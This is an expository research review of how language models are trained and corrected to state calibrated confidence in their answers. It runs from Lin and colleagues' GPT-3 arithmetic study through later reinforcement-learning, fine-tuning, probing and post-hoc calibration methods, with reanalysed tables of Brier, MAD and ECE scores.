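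The training set had roughly 10,000 examples, each with a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence. Fine-tuning taught GPT-3 to write the confidence after reading the question and the answer. In the tests, the fine-tuned model rated answers that the original GPT-3 had given, so training could change the confidence but not the accuracy.

The tests measure whether each particular answer is right, so Lin and colleagues' slides describe a sub-task's accuracy as a "proxy objective". Labelling each answer right or wrong is more direct, and they did this for the indirect logit, training GPT-3 to write "True" or "False" after each answer. Jacob Hilton, one of the three researchers, explained in TechTalks' *Can GPT-3 be honest when it speaks nonsense?* (2022) that cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, is a proper scoring rule. With true-or-false labels, it is therefore lowest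 when the probability of "True" equals the chance that the answer is right.

Cross-entropy works less well for written numbers. If the label is 59%, the model gets no more credit for 58% than for 3%, because the loss treats them as unrelated tokens. If true-or-false labels taught a model to write 100% after right answers and 0% after wrong ones, then under greedy decoding it would write whichever was more probable and never anything in between. Using sub-task accuracies as labels gives the model intermediate values to write.

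Lin and colleagues also trained a version that expressed confidence with one of five words instead of a number. Each word covered a fifth of the scale, and they scored it as the midpoint of its range, so the lowest word counted as 10% and the highest as 90%.

### Why training had to stop early

Sub-task labels teach a model which kinds of question are hard, but also to ignore differences between questions of the same kind. If a sub-task has two questions and GPT-3 gets one right, both answers are labelled 50%. A model that gave 100% confidence to the right answer and 0% to the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score of 0, but training would push both confidences towards 50%, where the score is 0.25.

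Lin and colleagues tracked two errors on the training set. The error against the labels kept falling during training, but the squared error against the actual results fell at first, then levelled off or rose. They stopped training at that point, after about 2,700 examples, roughly a quarter of the set. They didn't use the test sets to choose the stopping point, and further training did not improve calibration on those sets.

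The indirect logit had no such stopping signal. Its training loss compares the model's predictions with the actual results, and it can keep falling as the model memorizes individual answers. Lin and colleagues think this overfitting probably explains the indirect logit's poor result on Multi-answer. If so, the comparison between the two trained methods was uneven, because only one had a signal for when to stop training. Holding out some Add-subtract questions for validation would have given both methods a stopping signal.

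Later researchers changed the labels instead. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) uses the same kind of percentage, but calculates it from repeated answers to a single question. In their 2026 work on reasoning models, Wang and colleagues average a question's success rate with the result of the particular answer, so right answers get higher labels than wrong ones.

### Results on the two test sets

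The table compares the models trained on Add-subtract with the untrained answer logit and the constant baseline, and lower scores are better. Lin and colleagues multiply both scores by 100, so a Brier score of 22.0 is 0.22 on the usual scale.

| Confidence measure | Multi-answer, Brier | Multi-answer, MAD | Multiply-divide, Brier | Multiply-divide, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, numbers | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
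| Verbalized, words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Answer logit, untrained | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

On Multi-answer, the verbalized numbers were clearly the best calibrated. The answer logit did worse than the constant baseline, as expected on questions such as "Name any number smaller than 621", where the probability is split among hundreds of correct answers. The indirect logit avoids this problem by scoring one answer at a time, but it was also badly underconfident. Only about a quarter of the answers in its training data were true, and its confidence seems to have stayed near that level.

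On Multiply-divide, the answer logit had the best Brier score without training. These questions have one correct answer and few ways to write it, so token probabilities work well. The verbalized numbers had about the same Brier score as the constant baseline and more than twice the baseline's MAD. Lin and colleagues conclude that verbalized confidence generalizes reasonably well to both test sets, but this is hard to accept for verbalized numbers on Multiply-divide.

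Ranking the four measures by Brier score gives exactly opposite orders on the two tests. Differences in overall confidence could produce this reversal, because a model that gives higher confidence to every answer will score better when most answers are right and worse when most are wrong.

### Recovering GPT-3's average accuracy

To investigate this, we need GPT-3's average accuracy on each set of questions. Lin and colleagues give medians across sub-tasks, but the means follow from the scores of their constant baseline. Its confidence *c* is the accuracy on the training set, and its MAD is the difference between *c* and the accuracy *a* on the test set. Its Brier score is a(1 − a) + (a − c)², so subtracting the square of the MAD leaves a(1 − a). For Multi-answer, with scores written as fractions,

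a(1 − a) = 0.341 − 0.311² = 0.244.

This has two solutions for GPT-3's accuracy on Multi-answer, 57.6% and 42.4%. GPT-3's accuracy was 31.1 points lower on Add-subtract, so it was either 26.5% or 11.3% there. The Multiply-divide baseline gives 26.2% for Add-subtract, so the first solution is the correct one. Lin and colleagues also trained on Multiply-divide, which provides two more baselines for checking the result.

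| Training set | Test set | Baseline Brier | Baseline MAD | Implied training accuracy | Implied test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | Multi-answer | 34.1 | 31.1 | 26.5% | 57.6% |
| Add-subtract | Multiply-divide | 15.3 | 8.5 | 26.2% | 17.7% |
| Multiply-divide | Add-subtract | 20.1 | 8.5 | 17.8% | 26.3% |
| Multiply-divide | Multi-answer | 40.1 | 39.5 | 17.6% | 57.1% |

The four calculations agree to within half a point, which is about what rounding in the published scores would cause. GPT-3's mean accuracy was therefore about 26% on Add-subtract, 57% or 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide.

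### A harder baseline

The constant baseline in the paper is easy to beat on Multi-answer because its confidence of 26% is far too low for that set. A constant equal to the accuracy on the test set itself is harder to beat. Its Brier score is 100 × a(1 − a), where a is that accuracy, which gives about 24.4 on Multi-answer and 14.6 on Multiply-divide. These scores are calculated from the tables of Lin and colleagues, who don't make this comparison themselves.

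*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) describes the *skill score*, a common way to express the improvement over a constant of this kind:

skill = 1 − (Brier score) / (Brier score of the constant).

A skill score of 100% is perfect, and a negative one is worse than the constant.

| Confidence measure | Skill on Multi-answer | Skill on Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, numbers | +10% | −6% |
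| Verbalized, words | −19% | +13% |
| Indirect logit | −38% | +20% |
| Answer logit, untrained | −53% | +29% |
| Constant at Add-subtract accuracy | −40% | −5% |

None of the four measures beats the constant on both tests. The constant gives every question in a set the same confidence, GPT-3's overall accuracy on that set. Verbalized numbers are the only measure that beats it on Multi-answer, by only 2.4 points of Brier score, and the only one that does worse than it on Multiply-divide, by a small margin.

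The comparison is harsh, because training only on Add-subtract can't establish a model's accuracy on the test sets in advance. Something can still have carried over from training even if the model loses to this constant. But the loss weakens the claim of good generalization, since most of the number model's 12-point lead over the published baseline on Multi-answer disappears when the constant is set at the right level.

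### Did confidence follow accuracy?

The published scores also set a lower bound on the number model's mean confidence, because MAD can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. On Multi-answer, mean confidence was at least 57.6 − 16.4 = 41%. The training labels averaged 26%, so the model's confidence rose by at least 15 points, though it would have had to rise by 31 to match accuracy. This is evidence that the model adjusted, since its confidence training included no questions about primes or perfect squares.

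On Multiply-divide, the same reasoning gives a mean confidence of at most 17.7 + 19.0 = 37%. Confidence should have fallen by about 8 points from the training average, but it may have risen by as much as 10. Accuracy was so low that the model had little room to be underconfident, so the true mean is probably towards the upper end of the range. Lin and colleagues describe the model as underconfident on Multi-answer, which suggests that its mean there was close to the lower limit of 41%.

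If both means were near these limits, GPT-3's average confidence differed by only about 5 points between two sets on which its accuracy differed by 40 points. The model may have become more confident on unfamiliar questions in general, which would improve its calibration on Multi-answer and worsen it on Multiply-divide. The scores can't confirm this, because overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others would allow a larger difference in average confidence. Reporting the mean confidence on each test set would have shown the actual difference.

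The number model's confidence still partly separated right answers from wrong ones within each set. The average squared gap between confidence and accuracy can't be smaller than the square of the average gap, so a MAD of 16.4% implies a calibration error of at least 2.7 points of Brier score. Because the total score was only 22.0, resolution (the part of the score that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones) must have been at least 24.4 + 2.7 − 22.0 = 5.1 points. On Multiply-divide, resolution must have been at least 2.7 points.

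By the same calculation, the indirect logit's resolution on Multi-answer was at least 5.5 points. Its Brier score of 33.7 is worse than a constant confidence would score, mainly because its confidences were far too low, not because it couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. A user with a small set of graded Multi-answer questions could have corrected much of that error by raising the confidences. These minimums are approximate because sampling noise also adds to MAD.

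### Swapping the training set

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Multiply-divide as the training set and the other two groups as tests.

| Confidence measure | Add-subtract, Brier | Add-subtract, MAD | Multi-answer, Brier | Multi-answer, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, numbers | 17.0 | 9.9 | 36.3 | 40.7 |
| Verbalized, words | 16.4 | 6.8 | 30.5 | 30.2 |
| Indirect logit | 17.3 | 15.0 | 43.9 | 49.9 |
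| Answer logit, untrained | 15.5 | 14.3 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| Constant baseline | 20.1 | 8.5 | 40.1 | 39.5 |

On Multi-answer, the number model's Brier score worsened from 22.0 to 36.3 and its MAD from 16.4 to 40.7, slightly worse than the constant baseline's MAD. Lin and colleagues write that verbalized confidence still outperformed the other methods on this test. Both the number and word versions did so by Brier score, but only the word version did by MAD.

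Their explanation is that GPT-3 was so bad at multiplication and division that the training set contained very few confidence labels above 50%, yet most Multi-answer sub-tasks needed them. The calibration curves suggest that the number model only writes exact percentages that appeared in its training, however easy the question is. If its highest available confidence is 50%, it will be underconfident by at least 40 points on a sub-task that it answers correctly 90% of the time.

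A missing vocabulary can't fully explain the drop, though, because the indirect logit can take any value between 0 and 100%, and its Brier score on Multi-answer also worsened by about 10 points. Both models had learned from a set in which 82% of the answers were wrong, which would lower their confidence even if every number were available. The word model's score changed least, from 29.0 to 30.5. It had only five labels to learn, each covering a range of 20 points, so it needed fewer kinds of training example.

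The number model's average confidence seems not to have moved towards the new accuracy at all. A MAD of 40.7 against an accuracy of 57% is consistent with a mean confidence of about 16%, a little below the average training label. The model's resolution must still have been at least 4.8 points, close to the minimum of 5.1 in the original experiment. So the model could probably still sort its answers to unfamiliar questions by how likely they were to be correct, but its overall level of confidence depended heavily on the training set.

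The results on Add-subtract are better evidence for generalization than any of the main results on Multiply-divide. Assigning every answer a confidence equal to GPT-3's accuracy on Add-subtract would score 19.4, and all four measures beat that. However, the change in difficulty was small, with accuracy rising from 18% to 26%.

The untrained answer logit had the best Brier score, as it did on the other test with one correct answer per question. Training GPT-3 to state its confidence helped most when questions had several correct answers, which made token probabilities misleading.

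### What the model had learned

A fine-tuned model could produce reasonable confidences in simple ways, such as copying its token probabilities into words or applying a rule like "large numbers are hard". Lin and colleagues ran several checks to see whether GPT-3 had learned something more.

The verbalized numbers did not simply copy the answer logit, because the two measures performed differently. The verbalized numbers did far better on Multi-answer, and the two measures' Brier scores were only moderately correlated across the Multiply-divide sub-tasks. The answer logit's Brier score on Multiply-divide was 5 points better, so the number model also failed to use some useful information.

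The model trained on numbers scored 7 points better on Multi-answer than the model trained on words, which scored about 3 points better on Multiply-divide. Lin and colleagues describe the two models' performance as similar, and their scores were highly correlated across the Multiply-divide sub-tasks, but the averages differ more than this suggests. Part of the difference comes from greedy decoding, which forces the word model to choose one of five values. When the researchers instead averaged the values of the possible labels, weighted by the model's probability for each, the word model improved from 29.0 to 26.0 on Multi-answer and the number model only from 22.0 to 21.5.

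The choice of words for the confidence levels made little difference. Lin and colleagues first tried "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", but used the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" for all the reported results because they worked very slightly better. GPT-3 learned to use the names as a code for the difficulty of the questions. It can't have relied on how people use words like "high", because the names don't express degrees of confidence.

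To test whether simple rules would do as well as the word version of the fine-tuned model, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the same confidence labels. Its inputs were three hand-made difficulty features: the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The researchers also compared the word version with a *linear probe* trained to predict whether each answer was correct. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal values.

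| Predictor | Multi-answer, Brier | Multi-answer, MAD | Multiply-divide, Brier | Multiply-divide, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-3, words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Hand-made features | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

Each version of the fine-tuned model clearly beat the hand-made features on only one test. The word model did so on Multiply-divide, but on Multi-answer the features had almost as good a Brier score. Compared with the number model, the features were nearly 8 points worse on Multi-answer, while on Multiply-divide their Brier score was 2 points worse and their MAD was about the same.

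The regression was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on addition and subtraction, which gave it no information about how hard it is to multiply or find a prime. GPT-3's pretraining data included text about all of these operations. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge in their slides, the check excludes only the particular rules they tried. A rule that included some general knowledge of which operations are difficult might have done better.

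Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning it. For each test question, they put between 1 and 50 randomly chosen Add-subtract examples in the prompt, with their confidence labels. They calculated the model's confidence as a weighted average of its five most probable tokens. They drew new examples for each question because the model tended to imitate the last example when the set was fixed. GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated with few examples and began to improve at 25. With 50, its calibration was close to the fine-tuned model's on both test sets.

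Fifty examples cover fewer than half of the 109 Add-subtract sub-tasks, and none involves multiplication or prime numbers. GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned what makes arithmetic hard from so few. More likely, it already had some internal signal related to difficulty and learned from the examples to report it. The Multi-answer result is more persuasive than the Multiply-divide result, because a model that just averaged the labels in its prompt would give a confidence of about 26%, which would look reasonable on Multiply-divide.

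The linear probe tested for such a signal directly. Its input was an *embedding*, a list of numbers representing each question together with GPT-3's answer. The probe's Brier scores were better than the constant baseline's by 2.9 points on Multi-answer and 1.3 on Multiply-divide, so the embeddings contained some information about correctness that carried over to these tasks. The gains were small, though, and by MAD the probe was worse than the baseline on Multiply-divide. The embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to recognize similar texts. Lin and colleagues expected the original model to give similar results but didn't test it.

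A probe can do fairly well on CalibratedMath just by recognizing the type of question, since accuracy differs so much between sub-tasks. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) prevented this by using only three-digit additions. It tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong. The probes used the model's internal activations at the equals sign, just before it answered. Most of them predicted whether the first digit of the answer would be correct with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

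Probes could also recover the first digit of the correct answer, even when the model was about to write a different one. Sun and colleagues found evidence that the probes were not doing the addition themselves. The numbers to be added were readable in an early layer of the network, but the probes could find the correct digit only in later layers, after the model had done more of the calculation. So at least one language model has internal information about individual sums that training on sub-task labels would teach it to ignore.

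*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) supports the idea that confidence training draws on an existing signal. It found that training mainly changed how a model's late layers turned that signal into a stated confidence. But the signal may be specific to certain kinds of question. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a probe for factual correctness performed close to chance on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

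### Whose uncertainty is it?

Lin and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from these checks that GPT-3 learned to express its own uncertainty. They treat this as a form of honesty, in which the model accurately communicates an internal state. Calibration alone wouldn't show that the model is doing this, since a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. They argue that imitation is unlikely here because GPT-3's arithmetic mistakes are so different from people's.

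A model can learn which questions GPT-3 gets wrong without access to GPT-3's internal state, because the confidence labels contain that information. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two large open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama predicted its own. When the models saw only the questions, they were about equally good at predicting either model's results.

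Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, point out that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. Models tend to get the same questions right, so a probe that predicts whether one model will succeed also works fairly well for another. They therefore tested their probes on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Probes that read a model's own activations then had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none on mathematics in any of the three models.

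Those probes read activations from the question alone, whereas GPT-3 also saw its answer before stating a confidence, so the result doesn't apply exactly to GPT-3, but it does make the claim about GPT-3's own uncertainty harder to support with arithmetic. Lin and colleagues could have tested this claim by training a different model of similar ability on the same labels and having it rate GPT-3's answers. If that model had rated them as well as GPT-3 did, GPT-3's stated confidences could still have been useful estimates of its accuracy, but they would not have been evidence that GPT-3 was reporting an internal state.

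## Whether trained confidence carries over to harder tasks and new domains

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on CalibratedMath using confidence labels they had fixed before training. Most newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question several times and states its confidence each time. Reasoning models usually get a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model is not penalized for claiming certainty every time.

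### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Their method is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Puri and colleagues later extended to lists of answers. Its reward for one answer is

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and q is the stated confidence. A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

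If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when the model reports q = p, so accurate confidence is best for any given answer. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, less than any answer with some chance of being right.

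Some other proper scoring rules would encourage deliberate mistakes. With a logarithmic penalty, a calibrated model's expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative until p reaches about 0.65. If a model had an even chance of being right, its expected reward for an honest attempt would be −0.19, but it could get 0 by answering wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotPotQA-Modified and, in a separate run, on 15,000 math problems from Big-Math. They tested each trained model on similar questions and on five or six other datasets.

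| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA-Modified | None (untrained) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | None (untrained) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
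| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse on the other datasets, while RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on them. Even so, the model trained on HotPotQA-Modified had seven times as much calibration error on those datasets as on questions similar to its training data.

The model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on the other datasets only from 0.46 to 0.39, while RLCR without the analysis reached 0.26.

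These averages are weak evidence about harder tasks, because the other datasets range from GSM8K, which is easy for most models, to SimpleQA, which is very hard. The RLCR model's average accuracy on them was only 6 points lower than on HotPotQA-Modified, and an averaged ECE doesn't show whether confidence fell where accuracy did. Damani and colleagues did find signs of overconfidence on unfamiliar datasets. When the model gave different answers to the same question, its confidences in them should have added up to at most 1, because only one could be right. They added up to about 1 on HotPotQA-Modified but to more than 1 on the unfamiliar datasets.

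### Confidence that stays on a few high values

Wang and colleagues tested whether reasoning models' confidence falls as problems get harder. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics and compared its results on MATH-500 (competition problems) and MinervaMath (university-level problems). Accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, but mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

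These figures imply the direction of the errors, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. ECE was 0.08 on MATH-500 and 0.23 on MinervaMath. The model must therefore have been underconfident by 6 to 8 points on the easier set and overconfident by 22 or 23 points on the harder one, so the hard-easy effect remained after training meant to remove miscalibration.

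Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidence values a model gives before reinforcement learning starts. Qwen3-8B and two other models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to the training problems, and even for wrong answers their confidence clustered at a few high values. Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model outputs. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model gives a confidence of 95% in 98 responses out of 100 and 50% in the other two. A confidence of 50% would earn a higher reward, but there is only a 15% chance that it appears at all in a group of eight responses.

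They also prove that the push towards a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already uses it. In this example, the push towards 50% is about a thirteenth as strong as it would be if the model used both values equally often.

A model can learn to rank its answers by confidence even when its confidence values are concentrated. The RLCR model's AUROC did not improve during training, but its average on the eight mathematics test sets was 0.82, up from 0.72 before training. The two results may differ because training used only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which excluded the easiest and hardest ones.

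### A label that mixes difficulty and correctness

To give the model more values to try, Wang and colleagues add a round of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which they call CalibSFT. They sample 50 answers to each training question and label each answer with

label = ½ × (share of the 50 answers that are correct) + ½ × (1 if this answer is correct, 0 if not).

If the model solves a question 20% of the time, its correct answers get a label of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.1. The average label is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, the same as the success rate. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones therefore does best by reporting the success rate. A model that can distinguish them does better by giving them different confidences. The label still understates how confident such a model should be, because even a plainly correct answer gets only 0.6.

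The fine-tuning trains the model's reasoning only on correct answers, but trains its confidence on both correct and incorrect answers. About 61% of the confidence labels were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions every time or never. Wang and colleagues therefore used 349 examples for each of the 100 possible labels.

This balancing makes the average label 0.5, which can make an accurate model underconfident. After fine-tuning alone, the model got 94.6% of GSM8K questions right, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31, which at that accuracy must be mostly underconfidence. Reinforcement learning then brought ECE back to 0.03. The table compares RLCR with and without the extra fine-tuning. The first six sets are mathematics and the last four are not.

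| Test set | Accuracy, RLCR alone | ECE, RLCR alone | ECE, CalibSFT then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| MATH-500 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| OlympiadBench | 63% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| AIME 2024 | 59% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| MinervaMath | 52% | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| AIME 2025 | 43% | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| HotpotQA | 66% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA | 55% | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| WebQuestions | 25% | 0.56 | 0.36 |
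| PopQA | 21% | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The gains were largest on hard datasets. Across the eight mathematics datasets, the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96, and across eight general datasets it rose from 0.51 to 0.73. But the model's confidence was still far too high on WebQuestions and PopQA, two datasets of short factual questions that it mostly got wrong.

Difficulty seems to account for much of the error outside mathematics. The model had similar accuracy on TriviaQA and MinervaMath, which otherwise have little in common, and its ECE on one was almost the same as on the other, with or without CalibSFT. But accuracy was also similar on HotpotQA and OlympiadBench, and RLCR alone had an ECE of 0.20 on one and 0.08 on the other, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain all of the error.

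### Separate confidences before and after reasoning

The CalibSFT label combines the model's chance of solving a question with the correctness of one answer. Yang and colleagues argue for keeping the two separate. In their terms, confidence is *capability-calibrated* if it matches the model's chance of solving the question, and *response-calibrated* if it matches the correctness of a particular answer.

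An estimate of a model's chance of success per attempt helps in deciding how many attempts to make. A model with a 30% chance per attempt has a 76% chance of at least one success in four. Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to estimate the per-attempt chance from the question alone. When they used these estimates to predict success within 16 attempts on MATH-500, the mean squared error was 0.007. Predictions based on knowing whether one sampled answer was right had an error of 0.040.

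In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model states its chance of solving the question, and the reward compares this with the share of its sampled answers that are correct. After answering, it states its confidence in that answer, and the reward compares this with whether the answer is correct. They trained two Cohere models on BigMathDigits, a set of 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

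They also found that when they trained both confidences together from the start, the first one collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. They therefore began by training the first one alone, for 400 of the 500 training steps in the smaller model.

The table gives the smaller model's ECE for the confidence it stated after answering. In the "swapped" version, the two confidences exchanged targets. GPQA is a set of difficult four-option science questions.

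| Test set | Accuracy, CALIBER | Correctness only | RLCR | Swapped | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 78% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The swapped version and CALIBER were practically tied on BigMathDigits and differed clearly only on the unfamiliar sets. With the 30-billion-parameter model, CALIBER had a lower ECE than the swapped version on all four sets, but that comparison may be less fair because the swapped version seems to have had a much longer first stage of training.

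The larger model trained with CALIBER reached an ECE of 0.03 on GPQA and 0.11 on TriviaQA, the lowest of any method tested. On SimpleQA its ECE was 0.40, slightly worse than the 0.37 of a method that uses a half-and-half target like the one in CalibSFT.

Another method in the comparison asked for confidence only before reasoning. With the larger model, it had an ECE of 0.02 on BigMathDigits, as good as CALIBER's, but an AUROC of 0.51, so it was giving nearly the same confidence to every answer. On SimpleQA, its accuracy was 5% and its ECE was 0.76, so its average confidence was still about 80%. Its low ECE on BigMathDigits came from learning the average accuracy there.

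### Probes trained on easy and hard questions

Yang and colleagues trained probes on one dataset at a time and tested them on others. They scored each probe by the mean squared error between its confidence and the model's success rate over 100 answers to each question. A perfect probe would score nearly 0, while random confidences score about 0.27 on TriviaQA.

| Trained on | Tested on | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
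|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| SimpleQA | TriviaQA | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| SimpleQA | SimpleQA | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | SimpleQA | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| AIME | GSM8K | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| AIME | AIME | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| GSM8K | AIME | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Probes trained on hard questions did badly on easy ones when the questions were factual, but mostly worked when they were mathematical. This is probably because the models got only 2% to 4% of SimpleQA questions right, so almost all the labels used to train a probe on SimpleQA were for wrong answers. When tested on TriviaQA, the gpt-oss-20b probe trained on SimpleQA did about as badly as a probe that gave close to 0% confidence for every question, although the model got 65% right.

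AIME, a US school mathematics competition, is also hard, but the models solved 21% to 69% of its recent problems. The older AIME problems used for training probably gave the probes many successes as well as failures. GPT-3's multiplication and division training set had the same weakness as SimpleQA.

The probes trained on TriviaQA had small errors on SimpleQA, but always predicting the model's average accuracy, *a*, would do better. That constant prediction would score no worse than a(1 − a), which is 0.02 for Olmo, 0.03 for Qwen and 0.04 for gpt-oss-20b. The probes scored about twice that, so they were still too confident.

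Probes did worst when both subject and difficulty changed. Those trained on GSM8K scored between 0.52 and 0.86 on SimpleQA. For gpt-oss-20b, that means the probe typically gave more than 90% confidence to questions the model almost never answered correctly. Training on TriviaQA and GSM8K together didn't reliably help. On SimpleQA it improved results for gpt-oss-20b but made almost no difference for the other two models, and on MATH-500 it did worse than training on GSM8K alone for all three.

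### Moving a correction between easy and hard sets

Researchers can also correct a model's confidences afterwards, without changing the model. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, did this with GSM8K and GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer, which stays close to 100% once the model has written out its working. One of their corrections, isotonic regression, replaces each confidence with the accuracy of labelled answers that had similar confidence, without reversing the confidence order of any two answers.

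| Model and test set | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, correction fitted on the same set | ECE, correction fitted on the other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82% | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35% | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 70% | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Corrections fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard, while those fitted on GSMHard worsened it on GSM8K. Ma and colleagues call this transfer strongly asymmetric. But the ECE after transfer was similar in both directions, at 0.36 and 0.41 for Llama and 0.30 and 0.26 for Qwen. The asymmetry comes from the ECE before correction, which differed between the two datasets.

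If a model is nearly certain of every answer, a correction mostly replaces that certainty with the model's average accuracy on the set used to fit it. Applying the correction to a different set then leaves an error of about the difference in accuracy between the two sets, which is 47 points for Llama. Llama began 62 points too confident on the hard set and 17 points too confident on the easy set, so the transferred correction reduces the error on the hard set and increases it on the easy one. Even the improvement doesn't show that the correction suited the new questions.

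A second type of correction, which rescales the probabilities with a single number, gave a similar pattern, except that Qwen's correction from GSMHard lowered its ECE on GSM8K by 0.01. Moving a correction between models could be worse than moving it between datasets. Applying the isotonic correction fitted to Qwen raised Llama's ECE on GSM8K by 0.46.

The same problem affects thresholds for deciding when a model should decline to answer. Suppose a model answers only when its confidence is above 80%, and its answers are right 95% of the time on easy questions and 75% on hard ones. If a fifth of those answers are to hard questions, 9% will be wrong, but if half are, 15% will be wrong, even with the same model and threshold.

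*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds meant to keep errors below 10% of the answers given, with at most a 5% chance of exceeding that limit. On school science questions, errors exceeded the limit in about 10% of trials when the test questions resembled those used to set the threshold, and in up to 47% when the mix of easier and harder questions changed.

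Part of this result comes from how the researchers defined difficulty. They called a question hard if the model's confidence was low, and the threshold also used confidence. But the failures persisted when they defined difficulty by a different model's confidence. For two of the three models, setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level eliminated the failures in 500 trials where the mix did not change. However, the share of questions Qwen3-4B answered fell from 85% to 48%.

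### When a small labelled sample is enough

Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled questions from the target set were enough to improve calibration substantially, and that GSMHard needed fewer labelled questions than the easier sets. They argue that this is because a small random sample from an easy set contains few confident mistakes. If a model gets 96% of questions right, a sample of 50 will include about two errors.

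Fifty questions measure accuracy precisely enough to correct a model that is 62 points too confident, but not one that is 4 points too confident. With that many questions, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 7 points when accuracy is 35% and about 3 points when it is 96%.

A labelled sample can correct a model's overall level of confidence, but it can't add information that the original confidence lacked. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to state its chance of answering each SimpleQA question correctly. Correcting these estimates using other SimpleQA questions reduced their mean squared error from 0.47 to 0.03. However, the rank correlation between the model's confidence and its success rate was 0.02 before the correction and 0.04 after it, so the corrected estimates were hardly more useful than giving every question the same confidence.

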